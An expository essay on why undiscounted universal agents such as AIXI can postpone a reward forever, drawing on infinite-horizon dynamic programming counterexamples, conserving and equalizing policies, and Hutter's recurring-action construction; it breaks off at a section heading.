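# Why undiscounted universal agents can postpone a reward forever

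## What the agent maximizes, and how a best policy can fail to exist

A universal agent is an idealized decision-maker that starts with only the assumption that some computer program could generate its surroundings. It treats every such program as a hypothesis, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the programs by weight. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed the standard version, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it, but theorists use it to study perfect planning without limits on computation.

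An agent with a known last day has a best plan. If it has no last day and late rewards count as much as early ones, then in some simple problems acting later always looks at least as good as acting now. An agent that always picks the best-looking action then never acts and gets no reward. This can happen even if the agent knows its environment completely.

### The agent and its formula

In each cycle, the agent performs an action, and the environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, follow a common convention by keeping rewards between 0 and 1 and allowing only finitely many possible actions and percepts.

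The environment can respond to the whole history, including the cycle number, so rewards can change from cycle to cycle. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that if complete histories are treated as the states of the problem, each state occurs at most once in the agent's life. The agent therefore can't count on meeting the same situation twice.

The agent's lifespan m is the last cycle whose reward counts, and its goal is the highest expected sum of rewards up to m. It has to be the sum, because good play often earns nothing for a long time. In chess the only reward may come at the end of the game, and an agent that maximized just its next reward would play very badly. In cycle k, after history h, AIXI chooses the action

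$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_k\ldots e_m \mid h,\,a_k\ldots a_m)$$

where a stands for actions, e for percepts, r for the rewards inside the percepts, and ξ for the weighted mixture of all computable environments. In Hutter's 2003 version, each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight, and a program drops out once it contradicts the history.

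The formula is easiest to read from the right. For each possible course of events up to cycle m, the agent adds up the rewards and multiplies the total by the probability that the mixture assigns to those percepts given those actions. Summing these products over the last percept gives an average for each possible last action, and the agent keeps the largest. It then averages over the percepts of the cycle before, again keeps the best action, and continues back to the present. The maxima and averages must alternate in the order of events, because the action in cycle 7 may depend on the percept of cycle 6 but not on the percept of cycle 8.

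The informed agent, AIμ, uses the same formula with the true environment μ in place of the mixture ξ. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* gives Blackjack as an example of a known environment and driving a car as an example of an unknown one. AIμ is the cleaner test case for endless postponement because it has nothing to learn, so ignorance can't be the reason if it never collects a reward.

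When m is finite, both agents have a best policy, because each maximum in the formula runs over a finite list of actions and some action attains it. But m is hard to choose, since often nobody knows the lifetime in advance, and how long people are willing to run a system may depend on how well it performs. Letting m grow without bound seems the least arbitrary choice, yet Hutter kept m finite in 2003, mainly because the limit might not exist.

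### Scoring an endless life

There are two obvious ways to score a policy that runs forever without discounting (giving later rewards less weight). The undiscounted sum is the limit, as m grows, of the expected total reward over the first m cycles. The limit average is the limit of that total divided by m, where it exists. For any fixed m, the total and the average rank policies identically, because the average divides every total by the same number. In the limit, the rankings can differ, because a single reward of 1 adds 1 to the sum however late it arrives, but adds only 1/m to the average, which shrinks to zero as m grows.

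Three things can go wrong with such scores. The value may be infinite or have no limit. It may be finite, but no policy attains it. Or optimal policies may exist, but with ties that let the agent defer the reward for any length of time.

The sum of rewards can't rank two policies whose totals are both infinite, such as one that earns 1 in every cycle and one that earns 1/2 in every cycle. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that with an unbounded total any policy could look arbitrarily good or bad if it ran long enough, and offers the average reward per stage as one alternative. When a model allows costs as well as rewards, the running total may also swing back and forth forever. Bertsekas (2016), in *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming*, therefore defines the cost of an endless policy as an upper limit, roughly the highest level to which the running totals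 keep returning.

The running average always stays between 0 and 1, but it need not converge either. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives a sequence of rewards that starts with one 1, two 0s, four 1s and eight 0s, with each run twice as long as the last. The average is exactly 1/3 after every run of zeros (1/3, 5/15, 21/63) and returns to about 2/3 after every later run of ones, so it has no limit.

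Keeping the total reward finite does not guarantee that a best policy exists. Shane Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), single out environments whose expected total reward is finite, and observe that these do not require discounting. The sum is then well defined, but an example with a total that never exceeds 1 shows that there may be no policy that achieves the best possible value.

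### The wait-or-take example

The example comes from the introduction to Hutter's 2006 paper. In each cycle k, the agent either waits and receives no reward, or takes a one-time reward of (k−1)/k and receives nothing afterward. Nothing is random, and the agent knows the rules.

| Cycle k in which the agent takes | Reward, (k−1)/k | Reward if it takes one cycle later | Gain from the extra wait | Shortfall from 1 |
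|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6667 | 0.1667 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9091 | 0.0091 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.9901 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

One more cycle of waiting before taking always adds 1/(k(k+1)). The gain shrinks quickly but never reaches zero.

If the agent lives for m cycles, its best policy is to wait and take in the last one, which earns (m−1)/m. An agent that lives for 100 cycles earns 0.99. If there is no last cycle, taking one cycle later always earns more, so no policy that eventually takes is best. Never taking earns 0, which is worse than nearly all of those policies. Randomizing doesn't help, because a policy that chooses when to take at random earns a weighted average of numbers below 1, which is also below 1.

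The possible earnings in wait-or-take are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Their least upper bound, or supremum, is 1, but no policy earns 1, so the earnings have no maximum. Leike and Hutter define the optimal value as the supremum over policies and call a policy optimal only if it attains that value, so wait-or-take has an optimal value of 1 and no optimal policy. Policies can still come arbitrarily close. Taking in cycle 100 is within 0.01 of the optimal value, and taking in cycle 1,000,000 is within a millionth. A policy within ε of the optimal value is called ε-optimal.

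We still need to work out what an agent built to maximize reward would do when no best policy exists. There are two ways to see why it would wait. The first is to take the best policy for each lifespan m and let m grow. In any given cycle, the best policy waits once m is large enough. For example, it waits in cycle 50 whenever m is above 50. The limit of these policies therefore waits in every cycle and earns 0, although the policies themselves earn amounts that approach 1. Hutter means this limit when he writes that the reward-maximizing agent for unbounded m always waits. Taken literally, the phrase is a little loose, since no policy maximizes the undiscounted sum of rewards.

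The second way is to let the agent compare its options afresh in each cycle. In cycle k, taking the reward is worth (k−1)/k, while waiting is valued at 1, the supremum of what the later opportunities offer. Waiting therefore wins in every cycle, though by a shrinking margin, and the agent never takes the reward. Each comparison is correct about what the agent could still earn, but does not account for whether an agent that keeps choosing this way will ever earn it.

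Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use the same example as a caution in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which extends AIXI to goals other than reward. They attribute the problem to a lack of continuity. The payoff rises towards 1 as the agent waits longer and longer to take the reward, but it is 0 if the agent never takes it.

A best policy can also fail to exist when the reward recurs. Suppose that taking the reward in cycle k secured (k−1)/k in every later cycle. The limit average would then be (k−1)/k, which increases with k, so no cycle would be the best time to take it. The same problem can occur in gambling houses, which are decision problems where the player chooses a probability distribution for the next position at each stage. *Pathwise uniform value in gambling houses and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2015) notes that no strategy may attain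 the supremum of the long-run average payoff in these problems, though ε-optimal strategies always exist.

Both versions of wait-or-take need an environment that keeps track of the date, and so has infinitely many states. In *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*, Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 result by Neyman: a problem with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, provided that the score stays between the lower and upper limits of the running average. They then give a three-state problem that has no optimal policy because its score doesn't meet this condition. The stages come in an endless series of pairs, and in each pair the decision-maker chooses whether to receive 1 in the first stage or the second. The score puts half its weight evenly on the first stages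 and the other half on a vanishingly sparse part of the second stages. A policy secures all of that second half by choosing the second stage at regular intervals, however long the intervals are. Doing so in one pair out of 512 scores about 0.999. Doing so more rarely scores closer to the problem's value of 1, but no policy attains that value, and never choosing the second stage scores only 0.5.

That score is rather contrived, and the result is reassuring for small, well-behaved problems. It is less reassuring for a universal agent, for which every history is a new state.

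### Patience is the cause

The mechanism behind delay in wait-or-take is close to the reverse of present bias, which economists and psychologists often use to explain human procrastination. People mind a one-day delay more when a reward is due now than when it is due in a year, a pattern that Hutter also mentions. Someone with this bias plans to start an unpleasant job tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes, the effort is immediate and seems greater, so they put it off again. Each delay is a mistake by their own earlier judgement.

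The agent in wait-or-take has no such bias, so more willpower wouldn't help it. It values a reward in cycle 5 and the same reward in cycle 5,000,000 equally, and its preferences don't shift as time passes. No single delay is a mistake, because taking one cycle later yields a larger reward. But if the agent delays forever, it never collects any reward.

### Ties that allow endless deferral

If taking instead gives a reward of exactly 1 whenever the agent does it, there are many optimal policies, since taking in cycle 1, cycle 2 or cycle 1,000 earns the same total of 1. Waiting no longer increases the reward, but it doesn't reduce it either, because the full 1 is still available afterwards. Taking and waiting therefore tie in every cycle. An agent that always breaks the tie by waiting earns 0, about the worst possible result, even though every action it performs belongs to some optimal policy.

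Ties between optimal policies are common in the theory of universal agents. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that, because of such ties, the definitions of AIXI and its informed counterpart are not unique. This is usually harmless, and Leike and Hutter say that an agent may break ties arbitrarily. But they work with discounted rewards, where the far future carries so little weight that a reward can't keep its full value however long the agent postpones it. Without discounting, the tie-breaking rule can determine whether the agent earns the full reward or none of it.

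Under the limit average, many policies tie. In many environments, an agent can follow any policy for the first thousand cycles, then switch to an optimal one and still get the same average, because a finite number of rewards doesn't change the average over infinitely many cycles. Suppose an agent earns 1 per cycle from the moment it starts work. Starting today and starting in a thousand years both average 1, so delaying another day never lowers the average, but never starting averages 0. In the original wait-or-take example, a single reward averages 0 over infinitely many cycles, so every policy scores 0 and waiting forever counts as optimal.

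Decision theorists have a test that separates good deferral from bad. A policy is optimal exactly when it is both thrifty and equalizing. It is thrifty if none of its actions gives up any of the optimal value, and equalizing if, roughly, it eventually collects the value still available. The test appears, for instance, in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) and, for problems with countably many states, in *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022). Wait-or-take fits the 2009 setting if one reads (k−1)/k as the chance that an attempt in cycle k hits the target. When taking always gives a reward of 1, the policy that waits forever is thrifty but not equalizing, while a policy that takes in any given cycle is both. In the original example, no policy is both, because waiting is the only action that preserves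 the optimal value of 1, and a policy that always waits never collects any of it.

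## Undiscounted dynamic programming: decision problems with no optimal policy, from the 1960s

Control theorists had already encountered problems like wait-or-take in the 1960s, while extending dynamic programming to processes with infinitely many states. Dynamic programming solves a decision problem by working backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Their standard model was the Markov decision process. In each cycle the process is in some state, the decision-maker picks an action, and the state and action together determine the reward and the probability of each next state. A policy is stationary if its action depends only on the current state, not on the date or on how the process got there.

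### The guarantee for finite problems

When a decision problem has finitely many states and actions, some stationary policy is optimal. Feinberg, in *Total Reward Criteria*, credits this theorem to David Blackwell and N. V. Krylov for total rewards. For the long-run average, Derman (1966), in *Denumerable State Markovian Decision Processes*, cites Dean Gillette's work and his own.

Half of the theorem is easy, because a finite problem has finitely many stationary policies that don't randomize, so at least one of them must have the highest score. Ten states with three actions in each, for example, give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such policies. It is harder to show that no policy with a memory does better than the best of these. One way is to start from discounting, where a reward n cycles away is multiplied by βⁿ, for some discount factor β below 1. For each β, some stationary policy is optimal among all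 policies. As β rises towards 1, the optimal stationary policy can change only finitely often, because the discounted value of each stationary policy is a ratio of polynomials in β, and two such ratios either coincide everywhere or meet at finitely many points. One policy is therefore optimal for every β close enough to 1. Theorists call it Blackwell optimal, and Sennott notes in *Average Reward Optimization Theory for Denumerable State Spaces* that in a finite problem it also achieves the best average.

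Both halves of the argument fail when there are infinitely many states. Even with only two actions in each state, there are infinitely many stationary policies, and their scores may have a supremum but no maximum. The policy with the highest score may also keep changing as β approaches 1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a universal agent, for which each history is a separate state.

### Move on, or stop for good

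The earliest counterexample known to Hordijk (1971), in *A sufficient condition for the existence of an optimal policy*, was one that Derman took from Ashok Maitra's 1964 doctoral thesis. In state i, the decision-maker either moves on to state i+1 or stops for good. Moving on costs 1 per cycle. Stopping at i costs a smaller amount in every later cycle, and this amount shrinks towards zero as i grows. If we count rewards as 1 minus the cost and set the cost of stopping at i to 1/i, this is the recurring version of wait-or-take, in which the agent receives nothing while it moves and 1−1/i per cycle forever once it stops.

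Derman's argument that no policy is optimal covers policies that randomize or use the whole history. If a policy has a positive probability p of stopping at some state i, its expected long-run average is at most 1−p/i, which is below 1. A policy with no chance of stopping keeps moving and averages 0. So no policy averages 1, although stopping at state 1,000 averages 0.999.

Whether stopping is final matters a great deal. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (Xia, Guo and Cao, 2020) discusses a variant from Martin Puterman's textbook in which staying in state i for a cycle pays 1−1/i and the decision-maker can still move on afterwards. A deterministic stationary policy still averages less than 1, because it either never stays and earns nothing, or remains forever in the first state where it stays. But a policy with a memory can stay i times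 in state i and then move on. When it leaves state n, it has collected n(n−1)/2 in n(n+3)/2 cycles, an average of (n−1)/(n+3). This average is 0.69 for n = 10 and 0.96 for n = 100, and it tends to 1. This policy also puts off the better states, but the delay does no harm because the policy collects rewards on the way.

For a nearly identical problem in *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models*, Ross gives a randomized policy that reaches the limit without any memory. In each cycle, the policy stays in state i with probability i/(i+1), so it stays there for i cycles on average before moving on.

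Xia and his co-authors explain that there may be no optimal deterministic stationary policy because the score can jump at the limit of a sequence of policies. They treat two policies as close if they choose the same actions in the first k states, for some large k. With finitely many actions in each state, any infinite sequence of policies contains a subsequence that approaches some limit policy. If the scores in the sequence approach the supremum and the score doesn't jump at the limit policy, then that policy is optimal. In Puterman's problem, the score does jump. The policies that first stay in state 10, state 100, state 1,000 and so on approach the policy that never stays. Their scores rise towards 1, but the policy that never stays scores 0.

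Xia and colleagues show that an infinite number of states need not cause such a jump. They keep the same states and moves, but each cycle spent staying in state i costs 1/i, and moving costs nothing. As policies wait longer before first staying, their costs fall towards 0. The policy that never stays costs exactly 0, so it is optimal.

### Fisher and Ross: later is better, but there is another chance

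Derman also gave an example in which a randomized stationary policy beats every deterministic one, and he left open whether a decision-maker ever needs a nonstationary policy. Fisher and Ross (1968), in *An Example in Denumerable Decision Processes*, settled the question with a process that has a nonstationary optimal policy, which does better than every stationary one.

An example in Ross's earlier report shows the same thing. State 0 costs 1 per visit and all other states cost nothing, so the aim is to avoid 0 for as long as possible. The process climbs from 0 through states 1, 2, 3, …, and in each cycle it has an even chance of rising one state or dropping to 0. At any state i above 0, the decision-maker can choose to stop climbing. The chance of dropping to 0 is then 1/2ⁱ per cycle, so the drop takes 2ⁱ cycles on average.

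A policy that always shelters at state i returns to 0 every 3−2/2ⁱ cycles on average. Its long-run cost per cycle is one divided by that number:

| Where the policy shelters | Average cycles between visits to 0 | Average cost per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| State 2 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| State 3 | 2.75 | 0.364 |
| State 10 | 2.998 | 0.334 |
| Never | 2 | 0.5 |

Climbing one state higher before sheltering always lowers the cost, which approaches 1/3 but never reaches it. Never sheltering is as bad as sheltering at the first opportunity. So far the problem has the same structure as wait-or-take. Ross proves that every stationary policy, randomized or not, has a cost above 1/3.

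But here the process keeps returning to 0, where the policy can choose again. It can shelter at state 1 for a fixed number of cycles, then at state 2 for a longer period, then at state 3 for a still longer one. The early periods don't affect the long-run average, which is exactly 1/3, the best any policy can achieve. A universal agent could follow such a schedule, since it knows the date and remembers everything. The schedule doesn't help it in wait-or-take or in Maitra's problem, because there the agent can take or stop only once.

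In the version that Fisher and Ross published, as Hordijk describes it, every stationary policy returns to each state after a finite average time, so this property doesn't guarantee that an optimal stationary policy exists. Hordijk simplified their process to show the jump numerically. As the state at which the policy switches from one action to the other gets higher, the average time between visits to state 0 approaches 6, but if the policy never switches, the average is 3.

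To stop the process from drifting away, Hordijk required, among other things, that for any small ε there be one finite set of states in which the process lands next with probability above 1−ε, whatever the current state and action. *Denumerable Undiscounted Semi-Markov Decision Processes with Unbounded Rewards* (Federgruen, Schweitzer and Tijms, 1983) has somewhat weaker requirements, but still needs a finite set of states that the process reaches in finite expected time from anywhere. Such conditions suit problems like managing a warehouse or replacing machines, but they can't hold for a universal agent, because its histories never repeat.

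### Why a discount factor close to 1 doesn't settle the matter

Discounting very slightly and using the policy that is then optimal does not reliably avoid these difficulties. Ross gives a problem in which it fails badly. The decision-maker incurs a cost of 1 per cycle until it chooses to leave. If it leaves after n cycles, it incurs no cost for the next n cycles and 2 per cycle forever after. Its average cost is 1 if it never leaves and 2 if it leaves at any time. Yet for every discount factor β below 1, leaving late enough has a lower discounted cost than never leaving, because discounting shrinks the endless cost of 2 more than the saving that comes first. At β = 0.99, leaving after 138 cycles has a discounted cost one eighth below that of never leaving. Every discount-optimal policy therefore has twice the best possible average cost.

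In Ross's problem the optimal time to leave changes with β, so no single policy is Blackwell optimal. But even when a Blackwell optimal policy exists, it may not be optimal under Derman's average criterion. Flynn (1974), in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*, gave an example with bounded rewards and finitely many actions, where one policy is optimal for every β sufficiently close to 1 but not under Derman's criterion.

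For example, take the rewards from the previous section that come in alternating runs of ones and zeros, each run twice as long as the last. Their running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. A discounted average is much smoother, because its weights fall off gradually instead of stopping at a particular cycle. For β near 1, it stays within 0.003 of 1/2. Suppose the agent must choose, once and for all, between this sequence and a steady reward of 0.4. The sequence has the higher discounted average for every β near 1. Derman's criterion scores a fluctuating average by the worst level to which it keeps returning, here 1/3, so it ranks the steady 0.4 higher. Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, in *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, work out all the ways in which the upper and lower limits of discounted and running averages can differ.

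### Where the missing value goes

The same literature led to the result that a policy is optimal exactly when it is thrifty (often called "conserving") and equalizing. Feinberg traces this result to Hordijk and to Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, who studied gambling problems. Hordijk's *Dynamic Programming and Markov Potential Theory* (1974) proves it for a general control problem, but a short calculation is enough when total rewards are never negative.

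Write V(h) for the optimal value after history h, meaning the supremum of what policies can still collect from there. In each cycle, compare V before the action with the expected reward plus the expected V afterwards. The difference is the loss in that cycle, and it is never negative, since no action can improve on the supremum. Adding up the first n cycles, the values in between cancel, which leaves

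$$V(\text{start}) = E[\text{rewards in cycles }1\text{ to }n] + E[\text{losses in cycles }1\text{ to }n] + E[V(h_{n+1})]$$

where h_{n+1} is the history with which cycle n+1 begins. As n grows, the first term becomes what the policy earns in its whole life. The policy falls short of the optimal value by exactly its total losses plus whatever value is still attainable, but uncollected, in the limit. Neither amount can be negative, so the policy is optimal only if both are zero. It is conserving if the losses are zero, and equalizing if the uncollected value goes to zero.

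In wait-or-take the value at the start is 1, and each policy divides it up as follows:

| Policy | Collected | Lost through actions | Uncollected in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take in cycle 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Take in cycle 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Take in cycle 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Toss a coin in cycle 100: take on heads, never take on tails | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Never take | 0 | 0 | 1 |

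Taking the reward in cycle k loses 1/k in a single step, because the agent gives up a value of 1 for (k−1)/k. Always waiting is conserving but not equalizing, because the full value of 1 is still available after any number of cycles. Maitra's problem has the same pattern with averages. Moving on never lowers the best average still available, while stopping at state i lowers it by 1/i.

An agent can check whether an action is conserving by looking one step ahead, but whether its policy is equalizing depends on everything it does afterwards. The equalizing condition is easy to overlook because it holds automatically in most textbook problems. If the agent has a last cycle, no reward remains after it. If rewards are bounded and the discount factor β is fixed, the value remaining after n cycles contributes at most a constant times βⁿ to the total, and this bound goes to zero whatever the agent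 does. An agent can take a conserving action in every cycle and still collect no reward only if its life is endless and rewards are undiscounted.

### An equation with too many solutions

Dynamic programming usually finds the optimal value from the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state equals the best available combination of reward now and value later. For wait-or-take, let V(k) be the optimal value in cycle k if the agent hasn't yet taken the reward. The equation is

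$$V(k)=\max\left(\frac{k-1}{k},\;V(k+1)\right)$$

Setting V(k) = 1 in every cycle solves the equation, and so does any larger constant, because waiting then always attains the maximum and gives the same value in every cycle. If V(k) = 5, for example, the value is 5 in each cycle only because it is 5 in the next, although no reward in the problem exceeds 1.

There are no other solutions. If V fell between cycle k and cycle k+1, then V(k) would have to equal (k−1)/k, and V(k+1) would be smaller. But V(k+1) must be at least k/(k+1), which is larger than (k−1)/k. V is therefore constant, and the constant must be at least as large as every available reward.

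By one of Hordijk's theorems, when the only decision is when to stop, the correct solution is the optimal value, which is the smallest function that never rises from one cycle to the next on the waiting path and never falls below the reward for stopping. Here that is 1. The usual numerical method, which repeatedly applies the right-hand side to an initial guess, also finds this solution if the guess is suitable. Starting from 0, it gives the values for an agent with one cycle left, then two, then three. With n cycles left, the value is (k+n−2)/(k+n−1), which rises towards 1 as n grows. Starting from 5, the method stays at 5.

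But finding the right solution doesn't help the agent. As the previous section showed, an agent that compares (k−1)/k with the true value, 1, waits in every cycle, just as it would if it believed that V was 5.

With a fixed discount factor β < 1, the waiting term becomes βV(k+1), so a promised value can no longer be justified only by the same promise at the next step. The equation has at most one bounded solution, because the largest gap between any two would be at most β times itself, and therefore zero.

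Near-optimal policies exist without discounting, and they can be simple. Feinberg cites a theorem by Donald Ornstein that applies to problems with countably many states and non-negative rewards. For any ε > 0, some stationary policy earns at least 1−ε of the optimal value from every starting state where that value is finite. In wait-or-take, the policy "take in the first cycle numbered 100 or later" earns at least 99% of the value wherever the agent starts. But maximizing against V doesn't lead the agent to this policy.

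### Two finer ways to rank policies

Theorists also tried to replace the total or average reward with a finer comparison between policies. One policy overtakes another if its expected total reward is at least as high for every sufficiently long lifespan. A policy is overtaking optimal if it overtakes all the others. This criterion avoids taking a limit of policies, the step that turned a sequence of good policies into one that waits forever.

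In wait-or-take, taking in cycle 11 overtakes taking in cycle 10 because it has earned more in every lifespan of 11 cycles or longer. Taking in cycle 12 overtakes both. The criterion ranks never taking last, tied with taking in cycle 1, which earns nothing. The limit average doesn't distinguish endless waiting from the other policies, because it gives every policy here a score of 0. Still, no policy is optimal under the overtaking criterion, because every policy that takes is overtaken by one that takes later.

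Blackwell optimality ranks them the same way. Never taking is worth 0 for every β. Taking in cycle k+1 is better than taking in cycle k whenever β is above 1−1/k², which is 0.99 for k = 10 and 0.9999 for k = 100. For any given β there is a best cycle in which to take, but no cycle stays best as β approaches 1.

The overtaking and Blackwell criteria give different results in the variant where the reward is exactly 1 whenever the agent takes it. Under overtaking, all policies that are certain to take the reward eventually are tied. Blackwell optimality favours taking it at once, because any delay lowers its discounted value for every discount factor β below 1. It therefore prevents deferral caused by ties, but not by a reward that keeps growing.

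Outside examples like this one, the finer criteria can be even harder to satisfy than the average. *A counterexample on overtaking optimality* (1999) cites a process, due to Brown, in which no policy is overtaking optimal, though one stationary policy overtakes all other stationary ones. The paper adds a process in which no stationary policy does even that, although the influence of the starting state fades at a geometric rate. A less demanding criterion, associated with Arthur Veinott, compares policies after averaging their totals over all lifespans up to m. In finite problems it agrees with Blackwell optimality. Flynn (1976), in *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming*, shows that the two can disagree when there are countably many states, and that neither guarantees the best long-run average.

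Hordijk shows in *Regenerative Markov decision models* that when a process keeps returning to one fixed state, the limits of discount-optimal policies, as the discount factor tends to 1, are optimal in this averaged overtaking sense. Wait-or-take doesn't meet this condition, because the agent can't return to an earlier cycle.

### Scores that give no single cycle any weight

More recent research concerns how far the finite guarantee depends on how one scores an endless life. A March 2026 paper by Flesch and colleagues uses what they call aggregation charges. A charge assigns a weight to every set of cycles. The set of all cycles has weight 1, and the union of two sets that don't overlap has the sum of their weights. Each single cycle, and therefore each finite set, has weight zero. For example, a charge that follows long-run frequencies gives the odd-numbered cycles a weight of 1/2 and reproduces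 the limit average wherever that exists.

A reward that comes only once adds nothing to a policy's value under any such charge, just as under the limit average, so every policy in wait-or-take is optimal. In Maitra's problem, stopping at i still has value 1−1/i, so no policy is optimal.

Abraham Neyman's 2023 theorem for finite problems rests on a principle about the time value of money. If the running total of one stream of rewards is never behind that of another, the first stream must score at least as high. The theorem shows that a single stationary policy is optimal under every score that satisfies this principle, so the choice of patient score hardly matters in finite problems. Flesch and colleagues point out that any Blackwell-optimal policy has this property.

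The theorem does not apply to the three-state problem from the previous section, where the decision-maker chooses between the first and second stage of each pair, because that problem's charge violates this principle. Always choosing the first stage keeps the running total at least as high as under any other policy at all times, yet it scores far less than a policy that occasionally defers, even though deferring brings in no extra money.

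The same paper gives a two-state example without exotic weights. The decision-maker starts with a reward of 1 per cycle. It can switch at any time, receiving 0 in that cycle and 3/2 in every cycle afterwards. Its score is half the long-run average reward plus half a discounted sum with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Switching in cycle n scores 5/4 − 1/2ⁿ⁺², which is 1.125 for the first cycle, 1.1875 for the second and about 1.242 for the fifth. Never switching scores 1. The long-run average is the same however late the switch comes, while the discounted sum increases slightly with each delay. Switching at any time is therefore better than never switching, but switching one cycle later is always better still, so no policy is optimal.

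Never switching is best under the discounted sum alone, and every switching time is equally good under the average alone. Only their mixture has no optimal policy, even with two states and at most two actions. An agent that cares about both the near future and the endless future can therefore face the wait-or-take problem in a very simple environment.

### How much an agent must remember to come close

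Even where ε-optimal policies exist, they may need a lot of memory. This is no obstacle in principle for universal agents, which condition on their whole history, but it is a major difference between countable problems and finite ones, where a policy often needs no memory.

The simplest illustration is wait-or-take turned into a game of many rounds. *No good Markov strategies for Büchi objectives in countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which the decision-maker walks away from a home state and wants to return infinitely often. After i steps it may try to go back, and the attempt fails permanently with probability 1/2ⁱ. Waiting longer makes a return safer, but never returning is also a failure. With only a fixed, finite amount of memory, the decision-maker succeeds with probability 0, because the risk per round doesn't shrink towards zero. If it instead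 walks 11 steps in the first round, 12 in the second and so on, the chance of ever failing is at most 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. No policy succeeds with certainty, since each return carries some risk, but a decision-maker that knows how many steps have passed since the start can bring its chance of success as close to 1 as it likes.

In 1979 T. P. Hill asked whether policies that use only the current state and the time step can always come within ε of the best probability of visiting a set of goal states infinitely often. Kiefer and colleagues proved that they cannot. In their counterexample, policies can succeed with probability as close to 1 as one likes, but every policy that uses only the state and the time step succeeds with probability 0.

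Their process passes an endless series of side branches and enters the nth with probability 1/n. Each branch contains goal states, but looking for them carries a small risk of permanent failure. The decision-maker needs to reach goals in infinitely many branches, but one goal in each of those is enough. A good policy therefore stops looking once it has reached a goal in the current branch, which takes one bit of memory. Without that bit, a policy either looks so little that it reaches only finitely many goals, or keeps looking after it has found one and eventually fails permanently. Knowing the date doesn't help, because in the final version of the process each state can occur on only one date. The one-bit policy can reduce its chance of failure below any ε > 0 by skipping enough of the early branches.

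When the objective involves rewards, the memory a policy needs depends on how the rewards are scored. In *Strategy Complexity of Mean Payoff, Total Payoff and Point Payoff Objectives*, Mayr and Munday (2021) consider a decision-maker that tries to maximize the probability that the individual rewards, the running total or the running average has a lower limit of at least zero. If each state has finitely many successors, ε-optimal policies need no memory for the individual rewards, a counter of the rewards so far for the running total, and both that counter and a clock for the running average. Randomizing doesn't reduce any of these requirements.

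A decision-maker needs a reward counter in processes where chance picks one of several branches and they must then make the matching choice. The number of branches grows without limit, so no fixed amount of memory can record which one came up. But the rewards differ along each branch, so the running total identifies it. Finite problems have optimal policies that need no memory, both for the individual rewards and for the running average.

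## Hutter's infinite-horizon AIXI and the agent that never stops working, 2000

Hutter introduced AIXI in his 2000 paper *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, where he called the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. He tried to remove it by letting the lifespan m grow without bound. This gave AIXI a well-defined action in every cycle, but he also found an environment in which an agent taking those actions works forever and never receives a reward.

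### Keeping the actions that recur

Any particular lifespan for the agent needs a justification. Hutter objected that discounting later rewards introduces a time scale, which also needs to be justified. He instead looked for actions that the formula still selects for arbitrarily long lifespans.

Take a cycle k and the history up to that point. For each lifespan m, the formula gives an action for cycle k, which we can write as $a_k^{(m)}$. Hutter collects the actions for lifespan m and all longer ones in a set, and then keeps only the actions that are in every such set:

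$$A_k^{(m)}=\{a_k^{(m)},\,a_k^{(m+1)},\,a_k^{(m+2)},\ldots\},\qquad A_k^{(\infty)}=\bigcap_{m\ge k}A_k^{(m)}$$

An action is in $A_k^{(\infty)}$ if it keeps turning up however large m becomes. The infinite-horizon agent may perform any action in this set.

If there are finitely many actions, the set of recurring actions is never empty. Raising m by one can remove actions from $A_k^{(m)}$ but can't add any. With ten possible actions, $A_k^{(m)}$ can shrink at most nine times, because the formula gives some action for every lifespan and so at least one always remains. Beyond some m, $A_k^{(m)}$ therefore stops changing, and the actions left in it recur forever. This argument fails with infinitely many actions. For example, if the best move for lifespan m were to name the number m, each action would be best for only one lifespan and none would recur.

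Because the construction compares actions rather than total rewards, it still gives the agent an action when the best total reward has no limit as m grows. If only one action recurs, the formula gives that action for all sufficiently long lifespans, so the ordinary limit exists. If several recur, Hutter allows any of them and mentions taking the first in some fixed order.

That choice can matter a great deal. In a small example (not one of Hutter's), a job takes two cycles, and the agent begins it in the first and receives a reward of 1 in the second. Whenever the agent isn't busy, it can begin a job or idle. If an odd number of cycles remain, it will have to waste one of them anyway, so idling now is as good as beginning a job now. Suppose that the agent breaks such ties by idling. Then, in every cycle in which it isn't busy, it would choose to idle for every second value of the lifespan,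 so idling always recurs. An agent that idles whenever idling recurs earns nothing, although doing one job after another would earn an average of 1/2 per cycle.

This can happen even though the problem has only two states and every finite problem has an optimal stationary policy. Beginning a job also recurs here, so a different rule for choosing among recurring actions would avoid the failure. In Hutter's own example, the agent has no other recurring action to choose.

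### Work and holidays

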